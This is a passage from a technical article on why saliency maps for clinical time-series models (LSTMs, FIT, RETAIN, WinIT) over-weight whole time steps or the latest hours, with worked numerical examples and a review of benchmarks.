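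How much harm a bright column does depends on the layout. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, list how many steps and features carry signal in each. From their counts, we can work out the precision of a map that finds exactly the right steps and gives all 50 features in them the same score:

| Layout | Informative steps | Informative features in those steps | Precision of evenly filled columns |
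|---|---|---|---|
| Rare time | 6 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Middle box | 30 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Positional | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Small middle box | 15 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Rare features | 40 | 6 | 0.12 |

The 2020 benchmark illustrates the failure with rare-time maps, which mark the correct time steps but do not separate the informative features within them. By these counts, four-fifths of the features at each of those steps should be bright anyway. (The benchmark paper describes the rare layouts as sparser, with under 5% of cells informative, where these counts give 9.6%.) The same error is far more serious in the rare-feature layout, which is closer to a patient whose decline shows up in lactate and a few other tests.

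Ismail and colleagues then gave the middle-box grids to an image network, which slides a small filter along both the time and feature axes. Its gradients were largest at cells where both the time step and the feature were informative. The temporal convolutional network's gradients were larger at the informative time steps, regardless of the feature.

Ismail and colleagues ran a similar comparison on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. A temporal convolutional network received each digit as 28 features over 28 steps, as 2 features over 392 steps, or as a single feature over 784 steps. The saliency maps were readable for the single-feature version and for the image network, but even two features made them harder to read. These comparisons rest mostly on example maps. Ismail and colleagues also warn against concluding that developers should treat time series as images, because in many cases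 this makes the model's predictions worse.

They attribute the failure to a conflation of the time and feature domains, but leave its exact mathematical mechanism as an open question. Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, relies on the maps usually identifying the important time step correctly.

### One multiplier for the whole hour

One possible mechanism is simple enough to work out by hand. The following example is our own illustration, not a finding from the benchmark.

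Take a recurrent network with a single unit that keeps a running total $c$. At each hour the unit forms a weighted sum of the measurements, and a gate $g(t)$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of that sum enters the total:

$$c(t) = c(t-1) + g(t)\,\bigl(w \cdot x(t)\bigr), \qquad c(0) = 0$$

The output is $c(4)$. The weights $w$ are 0.4 for heart rate, 1.0 for lactate and 0.3 for sodium. The gates are 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for the four hours, and we hold them fixed. The gradient for feature $i$ at hour $t$ is then $w_i \, g(t)$:

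| Gradient | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.36** | 0.08 |
| Lactate | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.20 |
| Sodium | 0.015 | 0.03 | **0.27** | 0.06 |

The three measurements at hour 3 have the three highest scores because the open gate multiplies every measurement in that hour by 0.9. Even sodium, the least important measurement, scores higher at hour 3 than lactate does at hour 4, although lactate is the most important and the unit gives it more than three times the weight of sodium.

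Every column also has the same proportions. Lactate accounts for 59% of the importance in each hour, heart rate for 24% and sodium for 18%. A model like this cannot produce a map in which lactate matters most at hour 3 and heart rate matters most at hour 4.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiply each entry by the patient's value, which helps a little:

| Integrated gradients | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
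|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.004 | 0.016 | **0.36** | 0.064 |
| Lactate | 0.005 | 0.03 | **1.80** | **0.30** |
| Sodium | -0.0015 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.006 |

Sodium at hour 3 now ranks below lactate at hour 4, because the patient's sodium is only half a standard deviation above average. Heart rate at hour 3 still ranks above lactate at hour 4. The scores add up to the output of 2.72, and lactate at hour 3 accounts for 66% of it.

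The unit is linear once the gates are fixed, so occlusion with zero gives exactly the same table. The multiplier therefore affects both gradient methods and methods that replace values. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) reports that FIT, which also replaces values, tends to mark many features within the same time step as important on MIMIC-III.

In a real LSTM, the running total also passes through a forget gate at every step, which discards part of it. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) derives how the score of an early step shrinks with each forget gate that follows. That shrinkage applies to every measurement in the hour, so in our example it would be part of $g(t)$.

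The multiplier can be very uneven across time. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines a transformer-type model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes. In the two patients it shows, maps based on gradients and Shapley values put most of the importance on the current step and almost none on earlier ones.

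### From one unit to a whole network

Real networks have many units, but part of the argument carries over exactly. In a standard LSTM, temporal convolutional network or transformer, each hour's measurements enter through the same set of first-layer weights. Let $u_i$ be the list of weights attached to feature $i$, one for each first-layer unit. Let $\delta(t)$ be the list of slopes of the output with respect to what those units receive from hour $t$. By the chain rule,

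$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,t}} = u_i \cdot \delta(t)$$

All measurements in an hour share the same slopes $\delta(t)$, and each measurement keeps its weights $u_i$ from hour to hour. When an hour matters, $\delta(t)$ is large, which raises the score of every measurement whose weights are not orthogonal to it. Integrated gradients follows the same formula, except that $\delta(t)$ is averaged along the path and the result is multiplied by the distance from the baseline.

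The single-unit example is the extreme case, in which $\delta(t)$ changes in size from hour to hour but never in direction. In a larger network, its direction can change too. Suppose one unit takes input only from lactate and its gate opens at hour 3, while another takes input only from heart rate and its gate opens at hour 4. The map then correctly marks lactate at hour 3 and heart rate at hour 4. The columns share one set of proportions only to the extent that the units' gates open and close together.

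Gates that respond to the patient's values also break the pattern. If the gate depends on the measurements of its own hour, the gradient gains a second term:

$$\frac{\partial c(4)}{\partial x_{i,t}} = g(t)\,w_i + \frac{\partial g(t)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,\bigl(w \cdot x(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose the gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At hour 3, the second term is about 0.23 times the weight of measurement $i$ in the gate. If sodium's gate weight is 1, its gradient rises from 0.27 to 0.50, and if the weight is -1, the gradient falls to 0.04. Input-dependent gates can therefore sharpen a column or blur it further.

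Even in a network with many units, the uninformative measurements together get little importance only if their weights are almost exactly at right angles to $\delta(t)$. Suppose one feature out of 50 is informative at some hour and its weights line up perfectly with $\delta(t)$. The other 49 have weights of the same overall size pointing in random directions, as they might if training had barely changed them. With 100 units, each of the 49 gets on average about 8% of the informative feature's importance. Together they get nearly four times its importance, so the weighted precision of the full column is about 0.2, with perfect recall. This matches the benchmark's combination of high recall and low precision, and precision falls further as the number of features grows.

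The mechanism also fits the results on images and single-feature series. An image network's small filter covers only neighbouring cells, so lactate and sodium feed different first-layer units unless their rows are close together. In a single-feature series, each step contains only one measurement, so there are no others at that step whose saliency the multiplier could raise.

This doesn't prove that the mechanism caused the benchmark results. Anyone with a trained network could test it by checking how close the columns of its signed gradient map are to being proportional to each other. A singular value decomposition measures this by splitting the map into fixed feature profiles, each repeated at different strengths over time. If the first profile accounts for almost the whole map, the map gives little information about which measurements mattered at which times.

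A year before the benchmark, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin gave a similar diagnosis in words in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (2019), writing that recurrent networks "blindly blend the information of all variables" into the hidden states used for prediction. Their alternative LSTM keeps a separate hidden state for each variable, which in the notation above gives each measurement its own $\delta(t)$. In one of their two versions, the gates are still computed from all the variables together, so some sharing remains.

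### Other explanations

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) suggest in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that the methods fail because they ignore the order of the time steps. A standard method treats a 50 by 50 grid as 2,500 unrelated inputs, while a recurrent network processes each value in the context of earlier ones. This may well explain why importance lands on the wrong step, but it is a less convincing explanation of bright columns, because the benchmark's maps usually found the right steps. The same methods also gave readable maps for a series of 784 steps when it had only one feature.

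Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a different cause, which they call feature leakage, in image networks. They stacked two blocks in each image: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and a fixed pattern that carried no information. The digit was on top in half of the images and on the bottom in the rest. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, but only the digit when it was always on top. When the position varied, the map for one image also marked where the digit appeared in other images.

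They proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has $d$ blocks, with the signal in one of the first $d/2$. For every sample, the gradient has the same size on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest. In an experiment with ten inputs, five of which could hold the signal, the trained network classified every test sample correctly, yet its gradients were equally large on all five. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small deliberate changes to its input, removed most of the leakage.

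Leakage is plausible in clinical maps too, because patients deteriorate for different reasons. Creatinine may decide the prediction for a patient with kidney failure, and a gradient map might then also highlight it for a patient with sepsis whose kidneys are fine. But leakage cannot fully explain the benchmark results. It would spread importance only to cells that are informative in other samples, and in the fixed middle-box layout, the cells outside the box are never informative. Precision was still low in that layout, though it was even lower when the block moved, as we would expect if leakage contributed.

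In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose a more general cause, which is that networks do not filter out irrelevant inputs on the way to the output. They replaced the corner of every training image in a standard set of small photographs with a patch of random pixels, which was useless for classification. The trained network's accuracy hardly changed, but its gradients on the patch were not zero. They conclude that saliency maps can be misleading.

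### Is the map wrong, or the model?

A nonzero gradient on a useless patch means that the network responds to the patch, so the random patch alone does not support that conclusion. The gated unit also responds to its inputs. Raising sodium by one standard deviation at hour 3 adds 0.27 to its output, and raising lactate by one standard deviation at hour 4 adds 0.20. The map describes the model correctly, and any problem with sodium's high score lies in the model.

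This is also an objection to the benchmark, because a network need not rely on exactly the planted cells. On the datasets built from Gaussian noise, it could classify accurately using many more cells or far fewer. A classifier could add up all 2,500 cells and use the sign of the total. In the small middle-box layout, the 225 informative cells move the total by 225 in one direction or the other, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 50, so the classifier would be wrong three or four times in a million. Its faithful gradient map would be the same at every cell, and the benchmark would give that map very low precision. A classifier that used just three informative cells would be right 96% of the time, and its faithful map would miss the other 222. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned to ignore the noise.

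In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both identified the class. A network trained on these images reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data, so that the correct map is known. A method that fails this test is unreliable for at least one network, but passing does not guarantee that it will work on a trained network.

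Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, instead modified existing datasets so that the correct attribution was known. They also found deficiencies in saliency maps, but the same objection applies because their networks were still trained.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran experiments of both kinds. First they defined a function that adds the squares of a few chosen cells in a 50-by-50 grid and ignores all the others. Integrated gradients and occlusion both had precision areas of 0.99 or 1.00 on it. This result was nearly inevitable, because both methods give a score of exactly zero to any cell that a function ignores. So when either method gives a nonzero score to an uninformative cell in a network's input, the network must respond to that cell, though perhaps only for the unrealistic inputs that the method creates.

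Next they trained a recurrent network on series with three features and 200 steps. At each step, a hidden state determined which of two features the label depended on. Integrated gradients marked 87% of the cells as important, although only a third were. Dynamask, their learned-mask method, marked 32%, and the area under its precision curve was 0.88, compared with 0.56 for integrated gradients. Dynamask looks for the fewest cells that reproduce the prediction, so about a third of the cells were enough to reproduce it on this network.

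The 87% overstates the problem. The integrated-gradients map put the cells in mostly the right order, but its scores had too little contrast. Crabbé and van der Schaar count a cell as important if its normalised score exceeds 0.5, so the figure depends on how the scores are scaled. The area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a map ranks informative cells above the others, was 0.91 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for Dynamask. A map that ranked the three features in the same order at every step would reach only about 0.75 if the two hidden states were equally common. The integrated-gradients ranking must therefore have varied between steps, though this may be partly because the values it multiplies by also differ between the states.

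The best evidence that the model shares the blame comes from changing only the training. In their 2021 follow-up to the benchmark, Ismail and colleagues repeatedly replaced the cells with the smallest gradients by random values during training and penalised the network if its output changed. The penalty acts on the output, so the network itself learns to depend less on those cells. The table shows how far the precision area of integrated gradients exceeded that of a random map, averaged over ten datasets:

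| Network | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | -0.083 | -0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 |

All the networks had a test accuracy of at least 99% under both kinds of training, so after ordinary training the temporal convolutional network and the LSTM with input-cell attention depended on uninformative cells that they did not need for that accuracy. The gains were modest. The plain LSTM remained worse than random, and the transformer's precision did not improve.

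The transformer result in the table covers only integrated gradients, so it does not settle whether attention-based models are hard to explain on patient records. Fan and colleagues conclude from their clinical benchmark that attention itself, used properly, is an efficient and faithful way to interpret predictions.

In another case, the problem lies mostly in the map. The gradients highlighted an uninformative block in Shah and colleagues' images, but setting that block to zero changed almost none of the predictions. The model was sensitive to that part of the image, since a digit drawn there would have affected the output, but the pattern actually there contributed almost nothing. A gradient map shows where a change would affect the output, and a reader can easily mistake this for what the existing input contributed. Occluding the whole block would have given it a score near zero.

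As with correlated inputs, whether the map should show a weak but real dependence depends on how the reader will use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that different uses call for different attributions. Their examples are credit risk, where the aim is to explain how a particular model scores an applicant, and biological discovery, where the aim is to learn from the data.

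A developer who finds a bright column can check whether it comes from the model by replacing every measurement in that hour except the top one. In the gated example, setting heart rate and sodium at hour 3 to their averages lowers the output from 2.72 to 2.22, while doing the same to lactate lowers it to 0.92. The two lesser measurements supply 18% of the output, so a map that hid them would be less faithful. Removing their effect would require retraining the model or removing the inputs. If a trained network's output barely changes in the same check, the column more likely comes from the method or the colour scale, and a different map may be enough.

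## The same error in intensive care records

Ismail and colleagues' benchmark consists of noise with a planted signal, so its results may not carry over to patients. But FIT and RETAIN, two methods built with medical records in mind, can also mark every measurement in an hour as important. FIT starts the scores of all measurements in an hour from the same total, and RETAIN multiplies them all by the same weight.

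### How FIT scores a measurement

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, for models that update their prediction every hour. When a new hour of data moves the prediction, FIT scores each new measurement by how much of that movement it reproduces on its own:

$$I(i,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{i,t})\bigr)$$

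$X_{1:t}$ is the record up to hour $t$, and $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's prediction from whatever stands after the bar. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one prediction stands in for another. If the model's risk is $p$ and the stand-in is $q$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when the two match, and is measured in nats. The first term of the score is the total shift in the prediction since the previous hour. The second is the part of that shift left unexplained when the model receives only measurement $i$ from the new hour.

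A network that takes a full set of measurements cannot run on just one, so FIT fills in the others. It trains a second network, the generator, to forecast the next hour's measurements from the record so far. The forecast is a multivariate normal distribution that includes the correlations between measurements. To score lactate, FIT keeps the real lactate value and repeatedly draws the other measurements from the forecast given that value. It then runs the model on each completed record and averages the predictions.

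FIT's performance depends heavily on the generator. On simulated data with a known answer, its area under the ROC curve was 0.72 with the learned generator. The area fell to 0.53 when Tonekaboni and colleagues carried the last values forward instead, and to 0.48 when they used averages, which is no better than guessing.

Suppose the example patient's predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60 at hour 3, a total shift of 0.75 nats. Suppose also that lactate alone would have raised the risk to 0.55, heart rate alone to 0.35 and sodium alone to 0.20.

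| Known from hour 3 | Predicted risk | Share of the rise in risk | FIT score | Share of the total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium only | 0.20 | 20% | 0.37 | 49% |
| Heart rate only | 0.35 | 50% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Lactate only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.75 | 99% |
| All three | 0.60 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% |

FIT ranks the measurements correctly but understates how much they differ. Sodium produces less than a quarter of the rise that lactate does but gets half of lactate's score. The three scores add up to 1.74, more than twice the total shift, because FIT, unlike integrated gradients, does not divide one sum among the measurements.

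At hour 4 the risk moves from 0.60 to 0.62. The total shift is 0.0008 nats, and no measurement can score more than that, even if it explains the whole change. Sodium at hour 3 scores over 400 times the highest score possible at hour 4. On a single colour scale, hour 3 is a bright column and hour 4 is blank. Yadav and Subbian criticise FIT's maps of circulatory failure for changing abruptly from one step to the next, and suspect that its step-by-step use of the divergence is the cause. The cap on each hour's scores would produce such jumps.

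The shared first term does not raise the score of a measurement unrelated to the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues show this with two independent features, only one of which affects the outcome. Knowing the irrelevant feature explains none of the shift, so the second term equals the first and the score is zero. A measurement that moves the prediction in the wrong direction scores below zero. For example, if sodium alone would have lowered the risk from 0.10 to 0.05, its score would be -0.39.

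FIT also did well in a simulation of this kind, in which the label changed at the first spike in one of three independent features. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ranking. FIT can fill a column only if the other measurements explain at least a little of the shift.

### Why a little explanation earns so much

The divergence depends on ratios of probabilities. Sodium raises the estimate by only ten percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.20, but that doubles it. The doubling adds 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42 nats, to sodium's score, and the other half of the formula subtracts 0.05. Raising the estimate from 0.55 to 0.60 closes the last tenth of the gap but adds only 0.005 nats.

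The logarithm causes only part of this. Close to the right answer, the divergence behaves like a squared error, which falls more over the first steps towards a target than over later steps of the same size. With a plain squared error, sodium would get 36% of the total for 20% of the rise, and the logarithm raises this to 49%.

The distortion is worst when the risk starts very low, as it does for most patients on most days. If the risk jumps from 0.01 to 0.60 and one measurement alone would have taken it to 0.05, that measurement produces 7% of the rise but gets 45% of the total shift. When the risk falls, the logarithm makes the distortion slightly smaller than it would be with a squared error. If the risk drops from 0.60 to 0.10 and one measurement alone would have lowered it to 0.50, that measurement gets 33% of the total shift.

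Correlation between measurements can also lead FIT to mark a whole column as important. Suppose the model uses only lactate, and its risk rises by 0.25 for each standard deviation by which lactate exceeds the generator's forecast. At hour 3, all three measurements are two standard deviations above forecast, so the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Suppose also that, in the generator, lactate has a correlation of 0.5 with heart rate and 0.2 with sodium. Given the real heart rate, the generator's expected value for lactate is one standard deviation above the original forecast. If we use that expected value in place of random draws, the risk is 0.35. Given the real sodium instead, the risk is 0.20.

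Heart rate and sodium therefore get the same scores as in the table, 0.62 and 0.37, even though this model ignores both. The scores are correct for what FIT measures, because an elevated heart rate is evidence of a high lactate. But they will mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. The gradients for both inputs would be exactly zero.

FIT can also give near-zero scores to a whole column of the map. If a model outputs the smaller of two independent measurements, neither one moves the prediction when the other stays near its forecast, so both score about zero even though together they determine the output. Tonekaboni and colleagues address this by scoring a group of measurements as a unit, but the user has to choose the group. Their example is heart rate and blood pressure, where uncorrelated changes can be a sign of instability.

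### One weight for a whole visit

In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) instead built a network that predicts from a patient's sequence of visits and produces its own saliency map. A linear formula converts each visit's measurements or diagnosis codes into a short list of numbers. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from most recent to earliest. One produces a single positive weight $\alpha_t$ for each visit, and these weights sum to one across visits. The other produces a list of weights $\beta_t$, each between -1 and 1, for the numbers that represent the visit. The prediction depends on the weighted sum over all visits.

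Because everything after the weights is linear up to the final conversion into a probability, the contribution of feature $i$ at visit $t$ has an exact formula:

$$\omega_{i,t} = \alpha_t \; W(\beta_t \odot e_i)\; x_{i,t}$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents one unit of feature $i$, $W$ holds the output weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This expression has the same form as the gradient of an ordinary network, with $e_i$ in place of the feature's first-layer weights. The visit weight $\alpha_t$ scales the whole column, and $\beta_t$ can change the proportions within it.

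Suppose RETAIN, applied to the example patient with each hour as a visit, puts a weight of 0.7 on hour 3 and 0.2 on hour 4. Let the middle part of the formula be 0.4 for heart rate at hour 3 and 1.0 at hour 4, which makes heart rate more informative to the network at hour 4. With the patient's values of 1.0 and 0.8, heart rate contributes 0.28 at hour 3 and 0.16 at hour 4, so the hour weights have reversed the order.

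The formula holds $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ fixed, although both depend on the measurements. If the high lactate made the network attend to hour 3, the formula leaves that effect out of lactate's contribution, while the higher weight also scales up the contributions of heart rate and sodium. The map then shows that hour 3 mattered, but not which measurement made it matter.

This did less harm in the data for which Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN. Their 263,683 patients had an average of 54 visits, with about three codes per visit out of 615 possible code groups. A code that does not appear at a visit has a value of zero and contributes nothing, so even a visit with a very high weight gives importance to only about three cells. In an hourly intensive care grid, every cell has a value, and a standardised value is zero only if the measurement is exactly average. Yadav and Subbian applied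 RETAIN to a grid with 231 features, and nearly all of them got high importance after the onset of circulatory failure.

*GARLIC*, a newer intensive care model, has a partial safeguard. It also combines a weight for each time step with a weight for each signal, but the signal weights within a step sum to one, so if lactate gains weight, the other signals must lose some. The map can still be diffuse because the weights can be nearly equal and because a later stage passes each signal's score on to the signals linked to it in a learned graph. A penalty during training keeps the number of links small.

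### What researchers have seen on patient records

The most direct observation comes from Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), who found in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* that FIT tends to mark many features within the same time step on MIMIC-III. They trained a recurrent network to predict death from 48 hours of data with 28 hourly measurements, and compared maps from several methods. Their own method, WinIT, and Dynamask spread the important observations over more of the stay. Gradient methods favoured later hours, and occlusion favoured earlier ones.

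This remark is in an appendix and refers to a figure of example maps. Leung and colleagues do not count how many patients show the pattern or how many features are bright at a typical hour.

The methods' designs also partly explain the contrast between them. WinIT averages a measurement's effect over the predictions of the following hours, ten in this experiment, and Dynamask penalises masks that change abruptly over time. Both would tend to spread importance along a row whatever the network did. WinIT also removes one measurement and keeps the others, while FIT keeps one and replaces the others. A measurement that the network ignores therefore scores exactly zero under WinIT, even if it is correlated with lactate. We would expect FIT's brighter columns from these formulas, but the maps do not show which method was more accurate.

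This error is harder to identify in patient data because measurements often change together. In the synthetic benchmark, Ismail and colleagues drew each feature independently, so a bright column in a layout with few informative features was an error in either the map or the network. In a patient going into shock, blood pressure falls while heart rate and lactate rise, and a good model may well use all of them. Someone looking at the map cannot tell the resulting bright column from one produced by a shared multiplier.

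Yadav and Subbian's study has the same limits. They compare 14 methods on HiRID, another intensive care database, but judge them by eye on two patients. They chose these patients because their seven-day records were complete and contained more than one period of circulatory failure. This is a sensible way to find out whether the methods can fail, but two patients are too few to show how often they do.

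The supplement to Ismail and colleagues' benchmark also includes medical data, brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing in the scanner. The supplement ranks the cells of each map by score and plots the scores, which fall roughly exponentially, as in the synthetic data, so a few cells hold most of the importance. But the plot does not show whether those cells share a time step, share a feature or are scattered across the grid, so it is not evidence for or against bright columns.

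### Numbers that do not measure the column

Quantitative results on patient records measure other things, usually with a removal test. Tonekaboni and colleagues, Leung and colleagues, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, all use such tests on MIMIC-III because nobody knows the correct importance scores for a real patient.

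A map can score well on a removal test by filling columns. One common version of the test deletes the 50 highest-scoring cells in each record. Leung and colleagues' grid has 28 measurements an hour, so a map with filled columns would delete everything from one hour and most of another. The prediction might change a great deal, giving the map a good result, even if lactate alone caused the change and the other 27 measurements in its column contributed nothing.

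Leung and colleagues also count the deleted observations at each hour, which shows how a method distributes importance over time. The count combines all measurements, so the same total could come from one measurement marked in many patients or many measurements marked in a few.

Yeo and colleagues come closer to measuring individual cells. They compare FIT, WinIT, Dynamask and Temporal Saliency Rescaling, among others, on both MIMIC databases, using severe SOFA values as a stand-in for the right answer. But their measures pool all the hours of a stay, so a method can score well by finding the hours when the patient was sickest, which contain most of the severe values, without distinguishing between the measurements in those hours. Ranking the cells within each hour would remove this advantage, though the result would still measure plausibility.

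Published results conflict even on simulated data, where the right answers are known. Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced the State simulation, in which a hidden state determines which feature drives the label. Crabbé and van der Schaar later used the same kind of simulation to test Dynamask. In the original test, FIT was the best of eight methods, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.17, compared with 0.04 for integrated gradients. When Liu and colleagues repeated the simulation, FIT had an area under the precision curve of 0.45 and integrated gradients had 0.93.

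The most likely reason is that the two papers count different cells as correct. Tonekaboni and colleagues count only the driving feature at the moment the state changes, which suits a method that scores changes. The other paper probably counts the driving feature at every step, since integrated gradients could hardly reach 0.93 otherwise. If so, a third of all cells are correct, and a map with evenly filled columns would have a precision of 0.33, only somewhat lower than FIT's.

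In the same experiment, Dynamask had a precision area of 0.36, even lower than FIT's and far below that of integrated gradients, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar had found Dynamask well ahead. RETAIN reached 0.52 here but 0.93 on a second simulation with three hidden states, which suggests that its shared visit weight does not necessarily ruin a map when there are only three features. Because results on simulated data disagree this much, a sharper-looking map of a real patient is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

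The evidence for same-time-step over-weighting on patient records comes mostly from visual inspection of a few maps. The formulas show that FIT and RETAIN can produce it, and the synthetic benchmark shows that gradient and occlusion methods produce it on trained networks. It is reasonable to infer from these two results that the error is common in maps of intensive care patients, but none of these studies has measured how common.

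Measuring the spread would be easy, because it does not require knowing which cells matter. For a map with 28 measurements and 48 hours, one could count how many different hours contain the 50 highest-scoring cells. If those cells fill whole columns, the count is 2. If they lie at random, it is about 32. Repeating this count for a few thousand test patients, with several methods on the same network, would show how often columns fill up and whether the method or the network makes more difference. Replacing the lesser measurements in the brightest hours, as in the check on the gated unit, would then show how many of those columns the network uses.

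## When importance lands on the wrong hour

A bright column marks the right hour, but other maps assign importance to the wrong hours, most often those at the end of the record.

### Why the latest hours look brightest

In a recurrent network, an early measurement can affect the final output only by passing through each later hour in turn, and each of these steps multiplies its gradient by another factor. If most of the factors are below 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The gates of an LSTM slow the shrinking but don't prevent it.

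Ismail, Gunady and colleagues worked out what survives in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The terms containing the network's recurrent weights die away first, which leaves the forget gates $f$. For the LSTM's running total $c$, the surviving part of the gradient from hour $t$ to the last hour $T$ is

$$\frac{\partial c(T)}{\partial c(t)} \approx f(t+1)\, f(t+2) \cdots f(T)$$

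If every forget gate is 0.9, 0.7% of the gradient reaches the first hour of a 48-hour record with hourly steps. With five-minute steps and gates of 0.99, 5.5% remains after going back one day.

This alone doesn't make the map wrong. The forget gates shrink an early hour's contribution by the same factor, so a map that is dark over the early hours may accurately show that they have little effect on the network's output. The 2019 experiments include one case where such a map is accurate and one where it is wrong. The data were grids of noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, and the class signal was in a block early, midway or late in the series. The overlap in the table is a weighted Jaccard similarity between the map and the data. Even a perfect map would score well below 1, so only the comparisons between scores matter.

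| Steps with the signal | Accuracy of the LSTM | Overlap, LSTM | Overlap, LSTM with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

With the early block, the LSTM's accuracy was barely above chance. It had not learned the signal, so a map that did not highlight the block was accurate. With the middle block, the LSTM was almost always correct, so it must have used steps 30 to 70, but its map still did not highlight them.

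A gradient map can highlight the wrong hours even when it is faithful to the model. Suppose the middle block covers 50 features, or 2,000 cells, and is followed by 3,000 cells of noise. A plain weighted sum would be 98.6% accurate even if each late noise cell had about 17 times the weight of a signal cell, because the signal cells all shift the sum in the same direction while the noise mostly cancels. Each cell's gradient would correctly equal its weight, so the largest gradients would fall in the noise hours. Adding up signed integrated gradients over blocks of hours would usually identify the right hours, since the signal block's total would be about 2.2 times the typical size of the noise's total.

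Brain scans gave a more realistic test. In each recording, the person performed a task and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest period could not identify the task, so any importance assigned to that period is an error. More than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring inputs fell in the rest period. Removing the top tenth of inputs on the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth on the map of a second network, which used input-cell attention, lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on earlier inputs that scored too low on its own map.

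Input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted mix of all the inputs so far at every step, so the gradient has a direct path back to early hours. It requires training a new model. In the version used for these experiments, every measurement in an hour also gets the same attention weight, so the shared multiplier that causes bright columns remains.

On MIMIC-III, Leung and colleagues found that integrated gradients favoured the latest hours under all three of their deletion rules. They suspect vanishing gradients are the cause, but the last hours before a prediction of death may well be the most informative. Counts of deleted cells cannot distinguish between these explanations.

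Carrying values forward makes the problem worse. If a lactate measured at 6 a.m. is copied into the next five hourly cells, and a network adds up the six values with a forget gate of 0.7, the 11 a.m. copy gets 34% of the credit and the original measurement gets 6%.

Plotting the total importance of each hour for a few hundred patients can reveal a recency error. If the totals rise towards the end along much the same curve for every patient, regardless of what happened to them and when, the curve comes from the network or the saliency method. Replacing the whole first half of the record shows which one is responsible. If the prediction changes even though the map gave those hours little importance, the map has missed something the network uses.

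### When the effect comes later

A measurement can also affect the prediction after a delay. FIT puts the importance at the wrong hour in this case, because it compares each prediction only with the one an hour before. Suppose lactate spikes at hour 2 and the model's predicted risk rises at hour 4. The prediction does not move at hour 2, so FIT gives the spike no importance. At hour 4 the prediction shifts sharply, but the record up to hour 3 already contains the cause. The model therefore reproduces the rise whichever hour-4 measurement FIT keeps, and all of them score close to the maximum. The saliency map shows a bright column at hour 4, two hours after the spike.

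WinIT removes a feature over a stretch of hours instead. Let $D_i(a,b)$ be the amount by which the prediction at hour $b$ changes when a generator replaces feature $i$ from hour $a$ to hour $b$, using only the record before hour $a$. The importance of the single cell at hour $a$ is a difference of two such scores:

$$I(i,a,b) = D_i(a,b) - D_i(a+1,b)$$

When $b = a$, the score is just $D_i(a,a)$. The subtraction is there because neighbouring values of a feature carry much of the same information. Deleting lactate at one hour would change little if the next value gave it away. WinIT therefore deletes the whole stretch and asks how much the first hour added. In the example, if the risk rises by 0.5 at hour 4, the scores for that prediction are:

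| Lactate at | Effect of removing this hour to hour 4 | Effect of removing the next hour to hour 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hour 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hour 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 4 | 0 | none left to remove | 0 |

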